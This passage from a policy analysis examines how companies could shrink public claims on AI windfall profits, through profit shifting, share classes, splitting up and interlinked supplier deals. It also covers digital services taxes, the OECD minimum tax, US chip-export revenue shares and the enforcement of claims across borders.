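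Since 1986, US law has let the tax authority revise such prices to reflect what the property later earns. Raising the price of property that succeeds without lowering the price of property that fails has the same drawback as a levy with no loss offset.

Companies can also ask arbitrators to stop a levy. The oil refiner Klesch brought claims against the EU, Germany and Denmark over the 2022 levy on fossil fuel profits. In 2024 a tribunal told Germany not to collect the 2022 levy from Klesch's refinery while the case continued, according to SOMO's *Klesch Group's legal paradox*.

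### How much profit multinationals shift

Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion of profit to tax havens in 2023. That was 34 percent of the profit that companies booked outside their home countries, and about 7 percent of all corporate profit. This shifting cost governments 7.6 percent of their corporate tax revenue, with losses of about 7 percent in the United States and 23 percent in the United Kingdom.

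The estimate is based on comparing profits with wages. In 2015, foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported profits of about eight times their wage bill, while local companies reported profits of about half theirs. The method counts the difference as shifted profit. Some of it could reflect more productive factories or offices, although earlier work by the same group found that differences in equipment, industry and research spending didn't explain it.

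Estimates made with other methods are also large. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (Fuest, Greil and colleagues, 2025) uses country-by-country reports from more than 3,600 companies and puts the worldwide tax loss at under $200 billion a year. *The State of Tax Justice 2025*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, puts it at $1.7 trillion over six years, or about $280 billion a year.

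These losses come from ordinary company taxes, and an AI levy would give companies a much stronger reason to shift profit. In the licence-fee example, moving a dollar of profit from a 21 percent tax to a 5 percent tax saves 16 cents. Adding the 25 percent levy raises the saving to 41 cents. Software is also easy to move abroad, and Gidron and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth of the big technology companies may explain why the share of foreign profit that companies shifted rose from about 22 percent in 2010 to 36 percent in 2015.

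Disputes over shifted profit can last for decades. In September 2023 the US tax authority sought another $28.9 billion from Microsoft, plus penalties and interest, for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of the prices that Microsoft's affiliates charged one another. Microsoft was still contesting the demand in the summer of 2026, and the authority was still auditing 2014 to 2017. At that pace, a dispute over AI profits earned in 2026 would still be open in 2048.

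Microsoft may yet win, and much of its foreign income comes from real sales. But its regional centre in Ireland earned about $50 billion in the year to June 2026, or 81 percent of the company's $62.3 billion in foreign income. The lower Irish tax rate reduced Microsoft's tax bill by $4.3 billion that year.

### Weakening a shareholding

A company can dilute a public shareholder by issuing new shares, but this harms the shareholder only if the company issues them for less than they are worth. Suppose a state owns 10 percent of a company worth $100 billion. If the company doubles the number of shares and gives the new ones to its founders, the state's stake falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. A right to a matching number of free shares would protect the state, but it would also make paying staff in shares more expensive.

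A company can create new classes of shares that carry votes but no financial rights, so a law that claimed a tenth of a company's votes could collect no money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, describes five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N have the same financial rights, but Class N has no vote. Classes T, E and F have votes on certain matters but no financial rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

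A company could also create a class of shares with first claim on its profit. If that class took the first $20 billion each year, the owner of a tenth of the ordinary shares would get $2 billion of a $40 billion profit instead of $4 billion. The state can avoid this by insisting on the same financial rights as the best-treated class.

Moving the AI business elsewhere before the law applies may be harder to stop. Senator Sanders's bill would make mixed companies separate their AI business from the rest and bar the two from owning each other or sharing directors, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Someone would still have to decide which business got the patents, data and customers. Existing shareholders would keep all of the non-AI business but only half of the AI business, so each dollar of value left in the non-AI business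 would be worth a dollar to them instead of 50 cents. The non-AI business could, for example, keep the training data and charge the AI business heavily for using it.

A public claim on a company can also lose value when the company's staff leave. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection's investors were able to share in that payment. If the founders of an AI company left to start a new one, however, there might be no such payment, and a public fund could be left holding shares in a company with an ageing model and few staff.

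A company with $1.9 billion of AI sales could get under the Sanders bill's $200 million threshold by splitting into ten companies with $190 million each. An anti-splitting rule would add up the sales of companies under common control. The government would then have to trace ownership, and the rule might catch small start-ups that share an investor. The bill also defines AI services by the computing power used to train the model, which gives developers a reason to train just below the limit. Faivre and Cen expect companies to exploit most thresholds of this kind.

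### Rewriting a pledge

A windfall pledge is the easiest claim to shrink, because the company drafts it. The value of a profit share depends on how the contract defines profit. For example, the humorist Art Buchwald was entitled to a share of the net profit from the 1988 film *Coming to America*. The film took in more than $200 million at the box office, but by Paramount's accounts it had made no net profit. A judge found parts of the contract's definition so unfair that he refused to apply them, and awarded Buchwald and his producer $900,000.

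A company could also cut its payment under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues propose by splitting up, because the rates rise with each company's own profit. A pledge should therefore bind every company that the signatory's owners control, including any created later.

According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of English law, a developer could hardly pay its pledge in shares if its shareholders objected and its constitution, or its parent company's, did not already allow it. The analysis also mentions a small risk that regulators would void an industry-wide pledge because it might break competition law.

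### Countermeasures when one model serves many products

The surest defence against relabelling and bundling is to charge the whole company, as BIRD does for small firms. Any narrower base requires somebody to separate AI from the rest of the business. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant with its office software and through its search business, and it reports these sales in different divisions. It divides operating expenses for AI infrastructure and training among its divisions mostly in proportion to gross margin, which is revenue minus direct costs. The divisions with the largest gross margins therefore bear most of these expenses, even if others use the models more. This would be a poor way to calculate AI profit for a levy, though it may be sensible for managing a company.

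A 0.5 percent royalty on Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion would raise $1.66 billion, about the same as a 5 percent royalty on $33 billion of AI sales. But it would apply the same rate to Xbox sales as to AI services, and a company that sold only AI would pay a tenth of what it would owe under the 5 percent royalty.

Faivre and Cen suggest that whatever a company advertises as AI should count as AI. A company could easily stop using the word for a feature in its office software, but a chatbot maker could not. They also consider a tax on computing power that companies buy from data centres, and note that large developers could escape it by building their own. Extending the tax to companies' own data centres would close that gap, but the tax would have to be a fixed charge per unit of computing power, because a company that uses its own computers pays no purchase price that could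 be taxed at a percentage.

More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinationals, and many began to apply it in 2024. If the affiliate in the licence-fee example had to pay 15 percent instead of 5 percent, shifting a dollar would save 6 cents under the ordinary tax, down from 16. With the levy, it would still save 31 cents, down from 41. The minimum tax would therefore remove most of the incentive to shift profits under the ordinary tax, but only about a quarter of it with a levy of this size. In 2026 the countries agreed to exempt US-based companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, from parts of the minimum tax.

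Refusing the deduction for the licence fee would work better, because the home company's taxable profit would return to $10 billion. A 2017 US tax reform limited deductions for payments to low-tax countries, cut the company tax rate and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. The share of US multinationals' foreign profit that went to havens then fell from more than half in 2018 to 41 percent in 2023, although Gidron and colleagues caution that the reform may not have caused the whole decline. Refusing deductions also penalises companies that pay affiliates for real work.

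A formula based on sales would make the licence fee irrelevant. Each country would tax a share of the group's worldwide profit equal to its share of the group's sales. If all the customers were at home, the home country would tax the full $10 billion, and if half were, $5 billion. Companies could sell through an independent reseller in a low-tax country, so the law would have to count sales by the final customer's location. The main drawback is political, since countries that host shifted profit would lose tax revenue. The European Commission proposed a formula system for the EU in 2011, but member states never adopted it.

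Audit rights are easy to include in a contract but expensive to use. The US royalty office's target for 2017 was to recover $2 for every dollar it spent checking payments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ONRR could improve ability to assess royalty collections, GAO finds* (2019). That figure excludes the underpayment that fear of an audit prevents, which may be the larger benefit. Penalties add little to that fear. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that the office collected about $3.2 million a year in civil penalties from 2021 to 2023, or roughly 3 cents for every $100 of royalties. Private licences often require the company to pay for an audit that finds a large underpayment, and a public contract could do the same.

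### Suppliers that are also investors and customers

Most of these countermeasures assume that only companies in the same group set artificial prices. In AI, companies with separate owners can have the same opportunity. OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. Microsoft also holds shares in OpenAI and a claim on its revenue. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI while selling its models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

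Two companies that buy from each other can shrink a claim by changing two prices at once. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of model access to a cloud company and buys $10 billion of computing from it. If both halve their prices, neither gains or loses cash, but a 5 percent royalty on the developer's sales falls by $250 million. To reduce a profit levy, the cloud company could charge $5 billion more for computing and pay $5 billion more for new shares in the developer. The developer would have the same cash and $5 billion less taxable profit. Its existing shareholders would lose nothing if the cloud company paid the extra $5 billion for the same number of shares.

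There is no sign that AI companies have set prices this way to avoid a public claim, and few such claims exist yet. A levy that covers cloud companies at the same rate would collect from the supplier what it lost from the developer, as long as the supplier's profit was above the threshold and the country could tax it. A royalty could instead be based on what outside customers pay for the model, whichever company bills them. Lowering that price would reduce the royalty, but the developer or its partner would lose revenue to those customers.

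## Whether a claim can be enforced across borders

Basing a royalty on what outside customers pay prevents most artificial pricing, but someone still has to enforce payment. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the United States and have customers almost everywhere. The United States has power over the companies themselves, while other countries where their customers live may have power over little more than those customers' payments.

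### What the home country can reach

The United States taxes companies incorporated there on their worldwide profit, with lower rates on foreign income. Under rules that took effect in 2026, an American company pays 21 percent on profit from domestic sales and about 14 percent on most profit from exports. It also pays 12.6 percent on its foreign affiliates' profit, minus a credit for 90 percent of the tax they paid abroad.

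Suppose the windfall company earns $40 billion in one year, half of it from foreign customers. If it keeps its models in the United States, the US government collects $4.2 billion on the domestic half and $2.8 billion on the foreign half. If an affiliate abroad owns the foreign rights and pays 15 percent tax there, the credit for that tax eliminates the US tax on the foreign half, and the affiliate's host country collects $3 billion. The foreign customers' countries collect no tax on the profit in either case.

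Moving the headquarters abroad is harder than moving the profit. Under a 2004 law, if an American company's old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of a new foreign parent, the United States generally keeps taxing the parent as an American company. Some companies got around this by merging with smaller foreign companies. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, legally based in Ireland, two days after the US Treasury tightened the rules.

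A company that transfers its models abroad also generally owes tax at home on their value, either at once or as they earn money. EU countries charge similar exit taxes. As with the sale to a foreign affiliate described earlier, moving is cheapest before anyone knows that a windfall is coming.

Computing is relatively easy to move across borders. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what is apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond to such taxes by looking for the cheapest jurisdiction, including abroad. Developers can train their next model elsewhere even though existing data centres stay where they are.

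Some governments can block the transfer of technology abroad, and Israel charges companies that transfer know-how it has funded. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese technology export rules. A developer that left the United States would still want American-designed chips, which need an export licence for many destinations.

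A levy can also be based on where the customers are instead of where the company is. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* records an objection by Dave Friedman and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey that a tax on American developers alone would favour their foreign competitors. A tax on every sale to an American customer would avoid this problem, and a developer that moved to Dubai would still owe it. But the United States would have to collect the tax from sellers abroad, as other countries already try to do.

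### Digital services taxes

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office or factory, and only the profit that belongs to that presence. A search company can earn billions from a country where it has only a small marketing office.

Digital services taxes avoid this rule by taxing revenue from local users. Tax treaties generally cover taxes on income, and governments argue that they don't cover taxes on revenue. Since 2019, France has charged 3 percent on revenue from online marketplaces and targeted advertising for groups with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. The United Kingdom has charged 2 percent since 2020 on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Italy and Spain charge 3 percent, and Austria charges 5 percent on online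 advertising.

The UK tax brought in £358 million in its first year, about 90 percent of it from five groups, and about £800 million in the year to March 2025. That was more than the government had forecast but less than a tenth of a percent of its total receipts. Companies passed some of the cost on to customers. Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 2 percent in the UK and 3 percent in France, and Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisers' bills for ads shown in the UK.

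Like any royalty on sales, these taxes weigh most on companies with low margins. The UK reduces this burden by letting a group with a low margin m pay 0.8 × m of its taxable revenue instead of 2 percent. A company with a 1 percent margin pays 0.8 percent, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. That would include a loss-making AI developer, even if the tax covered everything it sold.

Taxes on search engines, social networks and marketplaces probably don't cover chatbot subscriptions, because a chatbot is not obviously any of the three. The EU's latest proposal has a similar gap. It would charge 3 percent on revenue from digital advertising, online intermediation and the sale of user data, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). That would cover advertisements beside a chatbot's answers but apparently not the monthly fee. A government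 that wants part of an AI windfall has to add AI services to the list of taxed activities.

### The American response

Most companies that pay these taxes are American. Wham (2026), writing for a technology industry lobby in *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, calls the taxes discriminatory. Defenders of the taxes reply that the thresholds depend on size rather than nationality, and that France's tax has also applied to the French advertising company Criteo. In 2021 the US government approved tariffs on six countries with such taxes, then suspended the tariffs during international talks.

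Canada gave up its 3 percent digital services tax in 2025 under pressure from the United States. The tax became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue from 2022 onward, with the first payment due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada was selling nearly C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a tariff that stopped 1 percent of those sales would have cost its exporters about four times as much revenue as the tax was expected to raise.

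Other countries also retreated. India abolished its levies in 2024 and 2025, and Malaysia promised the United States in October 2025 not to introduce a discriminatory digital tax.

In April 2026 Trump threatened the United Kingdom with "a big tariff" over its digital services tax. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that in June he widened the threat to a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, which would override any trade deal. More than a dozen countries had a digital services tax at the time.

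Carrying out that threat has become harder. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not authorise Trump's country-by-country tariffs, and the tariff he announced to replace them could last only 150 days. The remaining legal route for punishing a tax is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. In July Trump said the government would investigate the EU over its fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In November the US trade office used the same law to make findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). A tariff over digital taxes would take months to prepare, but exporters would start to worry as soon as an investigation began.

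The EU is pressing on with its 3 percent levy anyway. António Costa, who chairs its national leaders' meetings, included the levy in his budget proposal for 2028 to 2034 on 21 November. Five days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the levy, estimates it would raise about €35 billion over the seven years. That is about 2 percent of the proposed budget.

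The levy is not yet law. The relevant directive would return to ministers in 2027. EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so an American threat to exports could block the levy by persuading just one of them to oppose it.

### The stalled plan to share out profit

Digital services taxes were supposed to be temporary. In 2021, countries negotiating through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reached an agreement with two "pillars", one of which was the 15 percent minimum tax. The other, Pillar One, would have let countries where the biggest companies have customers tax part of those companies' profit, in exchange for dropping digital services taxes.

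Its main rule, Amount A, would apply to groups with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. If R is the group's worldwide revenue, P its profit and Sᵢ its sales in country i, that country could tax

0.25 × (P − 0.1R) × (Sᵢ / R)

at its own rate. The excess profit is the same as in the levy used in earlier examples, but here the 25 percent is the part that countries may tax rather than the tax itself. The $75 billion that the levy collected from the windfall company would be taxable profit under Amount A, and the customers' countries would collect $18.75 billion if they all taxed it at 25 percent. The countries that tax the profit today would have to give relief, so the company's total bill would change little. Amount A is mainly a way to share tax among governments.

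The table shows what customers' countries could collect in a year from a company with $100 billion of revenue, half of it abroad, and no offices in those countries. The assumed tax rate for Amount A is 25 percent.

| Rule | Company makes a loss | 10% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit tax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% digital services tax covering AI | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
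| Amount A | 0 | 0 | $0.94 billion |

With those rates, Amount A collects more than the 3 percent tax only when the margin is above 58 percent. Nvidia's adjusted operating margin was 66 percent in the quarter to July 2026, so countries that buy its chips would collect more under Amount A if the sales were attributed to them. AI model developers have far lower margins.

The OECD published a treaty to put Amount A into effect in October 2023. At least 30 countries have to ratify it, and together they must hold at least 600 of 999 points, which are assigned by where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points and everyone else has 513, so the treaty can't take effect without American approval, which in practice requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments missed their mid-2024 target for signing it, and Trump declared on his first day back in office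 in January 2025 that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. In late October 2026 the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

### The global minimum tax

Pillar Two, the minimum tax that many countries already apply, covers groups with at least €750 million of yearly revenue. If an affiliate makes a profit of $8 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the shortfall from the 15 percent minimum is $800 million, ignoring an allowance for wages and equipment. The affiliate's host country may collect that sum. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group has staff and equipment can divide it among themselves.

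The exemption agreed in January 2026 for groups with an American parent covers the last two steps. The participating countries justified it by citing the United States' own minimum taxes. It also followed a threat by Congress to raise taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. Host countries can still collect their own top-up tax from American groups, but if a tax haven chooses not to, the customers' countries can no longer collect the tax instead.

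Even without the exemption, the minimum tax would do little for those countries, because the revenue goes first to the haven and then to the parent company's country. In *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, Lacey (2026) argues that American efforts to weaken the deal make it more important for the UK to keep its digital services tax. That follows if the aim is to tax sales to British users, since nothing else in force does so for companies that book their profit abroad. Keeping the tax would also leave the UK exposed to the tariff that Canada decided not to risk.

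### Washington's share of chip sales to China

In 2025 the US government used export controls to claim a share of cross-border AI revenue without a tax law or a grant. Companies need its permission to sell advanced chips to China. In April it stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20 there, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. In August it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of such chips in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

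No published rule required the payment. Nvidia's chief financial officer said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had not issued a regulation (Fortune, 2025). US export law also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

The US Constitution raises a bigger difficulty, because it bans any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government can charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that even a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value was an unlawful tax on exports, because a cargo's value doesn't measure how much the exporter uses the harbour. A charge of 15 percent of sales would be far harder to defend as a fee. The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but a court might not consider the agreement voluntary when the alternative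 was no licence. The companies had the clearest right to sue, but they had asked for the licences and did not want to lose them.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. This time the government used a tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for inspection before going to China, and Nvidia owes the 25 percent when they enter the United States. The Constitution allows duties on imports, so the tariff is much easier to defend than an export tax, which would be legally doubtful. Critics can still argue that the government routes the chips through the country mainly to tax their export.

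Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Trump had asked for 50 percent of the company's China chip sales and Huang had suggested 15 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang accepted 25 percent and called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". He also told the lawmakers that a 50 percent share would have made it very difficult to earn a profit (BigGo Finance 2026, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*). Nvidia's gross margin is 75 percent, so a typical chip sold with a 50 percent share would still have left 25 cents on the dollar before overheads. By the r/m rule, the 25 percent share takes about 38 percent of the operating profit at Nvidia's usual margin.

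The government has collected very little. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 chips under the August 2025 licences, and 15 percent of that is $9 million. Huang said Nvidia had never paid the government a fee or a percentage of revenue before the 25 percent arrangement, which suggests that the government did not collect even this. The Commerce Department then licensed nearly 580,000 H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, a 25 percent share of those sales would be about $4.4 billion. But in July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

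The first shipments appeared in Nvidia's August results and made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. Twenty-five percent of that is less than $240 million. Nvidia wrote off $400 million of unsold H200s and still left China out of its forecast of data-centre revenue, partly because Chinese officials first blocked the imports and then allowed only small quantities.

The buyer's government can therefore defeat a claim as easily as it can make one. The share also gave Washington a financial reason to approve exports it had restricted for security. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that export controls were neither bargaining chips nor "casino chips". A regulator that owns shares faces the same conflict, and Trump said in early December 2026 that he had also thought about taking a stake in Nvidia.

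The licence is a very strong method of collection, though. The government can stop the next shipment, so it doesn't have to find the company's profit or win a lawsuit. Few other governments control anything that AI companies need as much.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries buy their AI from abroad. In the simulation of an importing country described earlier, the foreign owner's rent reduces tax revenue, and the owner also uses part of its gains to buy the country's capital, ending up with about 70 percent of it. If the rent grows as AI spreads, the foreign share approaches 100 percent. A wealth tax on residents doesn't cover capital they no longer own, so the importing country has to collect from the AI revenue or the licence fee before the money leaves.

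Europe is also trying to own more of the industry. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion plan for "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, most of which had no funding yet. The plan's total is roughly what OpenAI spent in 2025.

Poorer countries have fewer choices, but some are simple. More than 100 countries require foreign sellers of digital services to charge value-added tax. At Kenya's rate of 16 percent, a $20 subscription raises $3.20, more than five times what a 3 percent digital services tax would raise. Customers pay most of this tax, so it is a weak claim on the developer's profit. But the United States has objected to such taxes less than to digital services taxes because they apply equally to local sellers. Kenya also treats 10 percent of a foreign digital company's local sales as profit and taxes that at 30 percent, which amounts to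 3 percent of sales whether or not the company makes money.

Collecting from a company with no office or bank account in the country is harder. The government can order banks to withhold part of card payments, or it can block the service, though blocking it would hurt the country's own people. Under a 3 percent tax, a company with $50 million of sales in a small country would owe $1.5 million a year. It might pay the tax to avoid these measures, or it might stop selling there.

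Sharing profit by sales also favours rich countries. Suppose a country has 1 percent of the world's people but buys only 0.1 percent of the windfall company's services. Its share of one year's Amount A would be $7.5 million of taxable profit, or $1.9 million of tax at 25 percent. If governments divided the same pool by population, the country would receive ten times as much.

The windfall clause takes that approach, since O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit people everywhere. Under their illustrative schedule, a company whose profit equalled 2 percent of world output would owe about $264 billion a year, or about $32 per person worldwide. That would matter in countries where annual output per person is a few hundred dollars. But poor countries would depend on a promise from a company they have no power over. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a more modest Global Fund for AI,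 which would use money from public and private donors to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training.

Earlier schemes for international benefit sharing show how much such claims depend on bargaining power. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore owes an international body a royalty. The royalty starts at 1 percent of the value in the sixth year of production and rises to 7 percent by the twelfth. This is an uncapped revenue claim between states, but it has not really been tested because so little production has taken place there. In 2025, governments created the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that profit from genetic data on plants, animals and microbes. The suggested payment is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, but companies paid almost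 nothing in the fund's first year because contributing is voluntary.

A scheme for influenza has done better. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The World Health Organization's members agreed on new terms in 2011, and companies that use the samples now together contribute about $28 million a year. They pay because they need samples that the countries control. No single resource gives countries the same leverage over AI developers, who can replace one country's web pages with another's. A group of countries that negotiated together over minerals, health data or access to their markets would have more to withhold.

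### Which court or authority could collect

A government often can't enforce a tax abroad, because courts in many countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, refuse to enforce another state's tax claims. A treaty on mutual assistance lets governments collect taxes for one another, but countries can opt out of collection, and the United States has. If a California developer ignores a foreign levy, the country that imposed it can seize the developer's money and property within its own borders but usually can't sue for the rest in California.

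Contract claims are easier to enforce abroad than taxes. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which commits their courts to enforce most awards by arbitrators in other member countries. An agency that writes arbitration into a royalty grant can therefore pursue a recipient that moves abroad. A statute that lets the state collect royalties like taxes, as Israel's does, makes collection easier at home, but it might also lead a foreign court to refuse to enforce the debt. Abroad, the agency would do better to sue under the contract.

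Clawbacks and upside-sharing clauses are also contracts, and the subsidised factory is usually in the state's territory. The state can withhold unpaid subsidy or take security over the building.

A shareholder's rights depend on the law of the country where the company is incorporated. A foreign government can buy a small holding on the stock market without permission, and if it owns shares in a Delaware company, it can sue there like any other shareholder. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. States with large funds, such as Singapore and Abu Dhabi, have also bought into unlisted AI developers. A poor country could do the same only by giving up other spending.

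| Claim | Who could enforce it against a foreign company | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty grant | Arbitrators, then courts wherever the company has assets | The company must agree to sign |
| Levy | The taxing country's own authorities | Most foreign courts won't collect it |
| Clawback or upside sharing | The agency paying the subsidy, then arbitrators | The agency may have paid out everything already |
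| Equity stake | Courts where the company is incorporated | That country can freeze the shares or change the law |
| Windfall pledge | The courts named in the pledge, if the distributor sues | Foreign governments are usually not parties |

Even allied governments face obstacles to holding equity across borders. The United States can review foreign governments' purchases of sensitive technology companies and order them to sell. Sanders's bill would also dilute every existing shareholder, so Norway's fund would lose half of its interest in the AI businesses of the American companies it holds shares in, and the Norwegian government would have to contest that in an American court.
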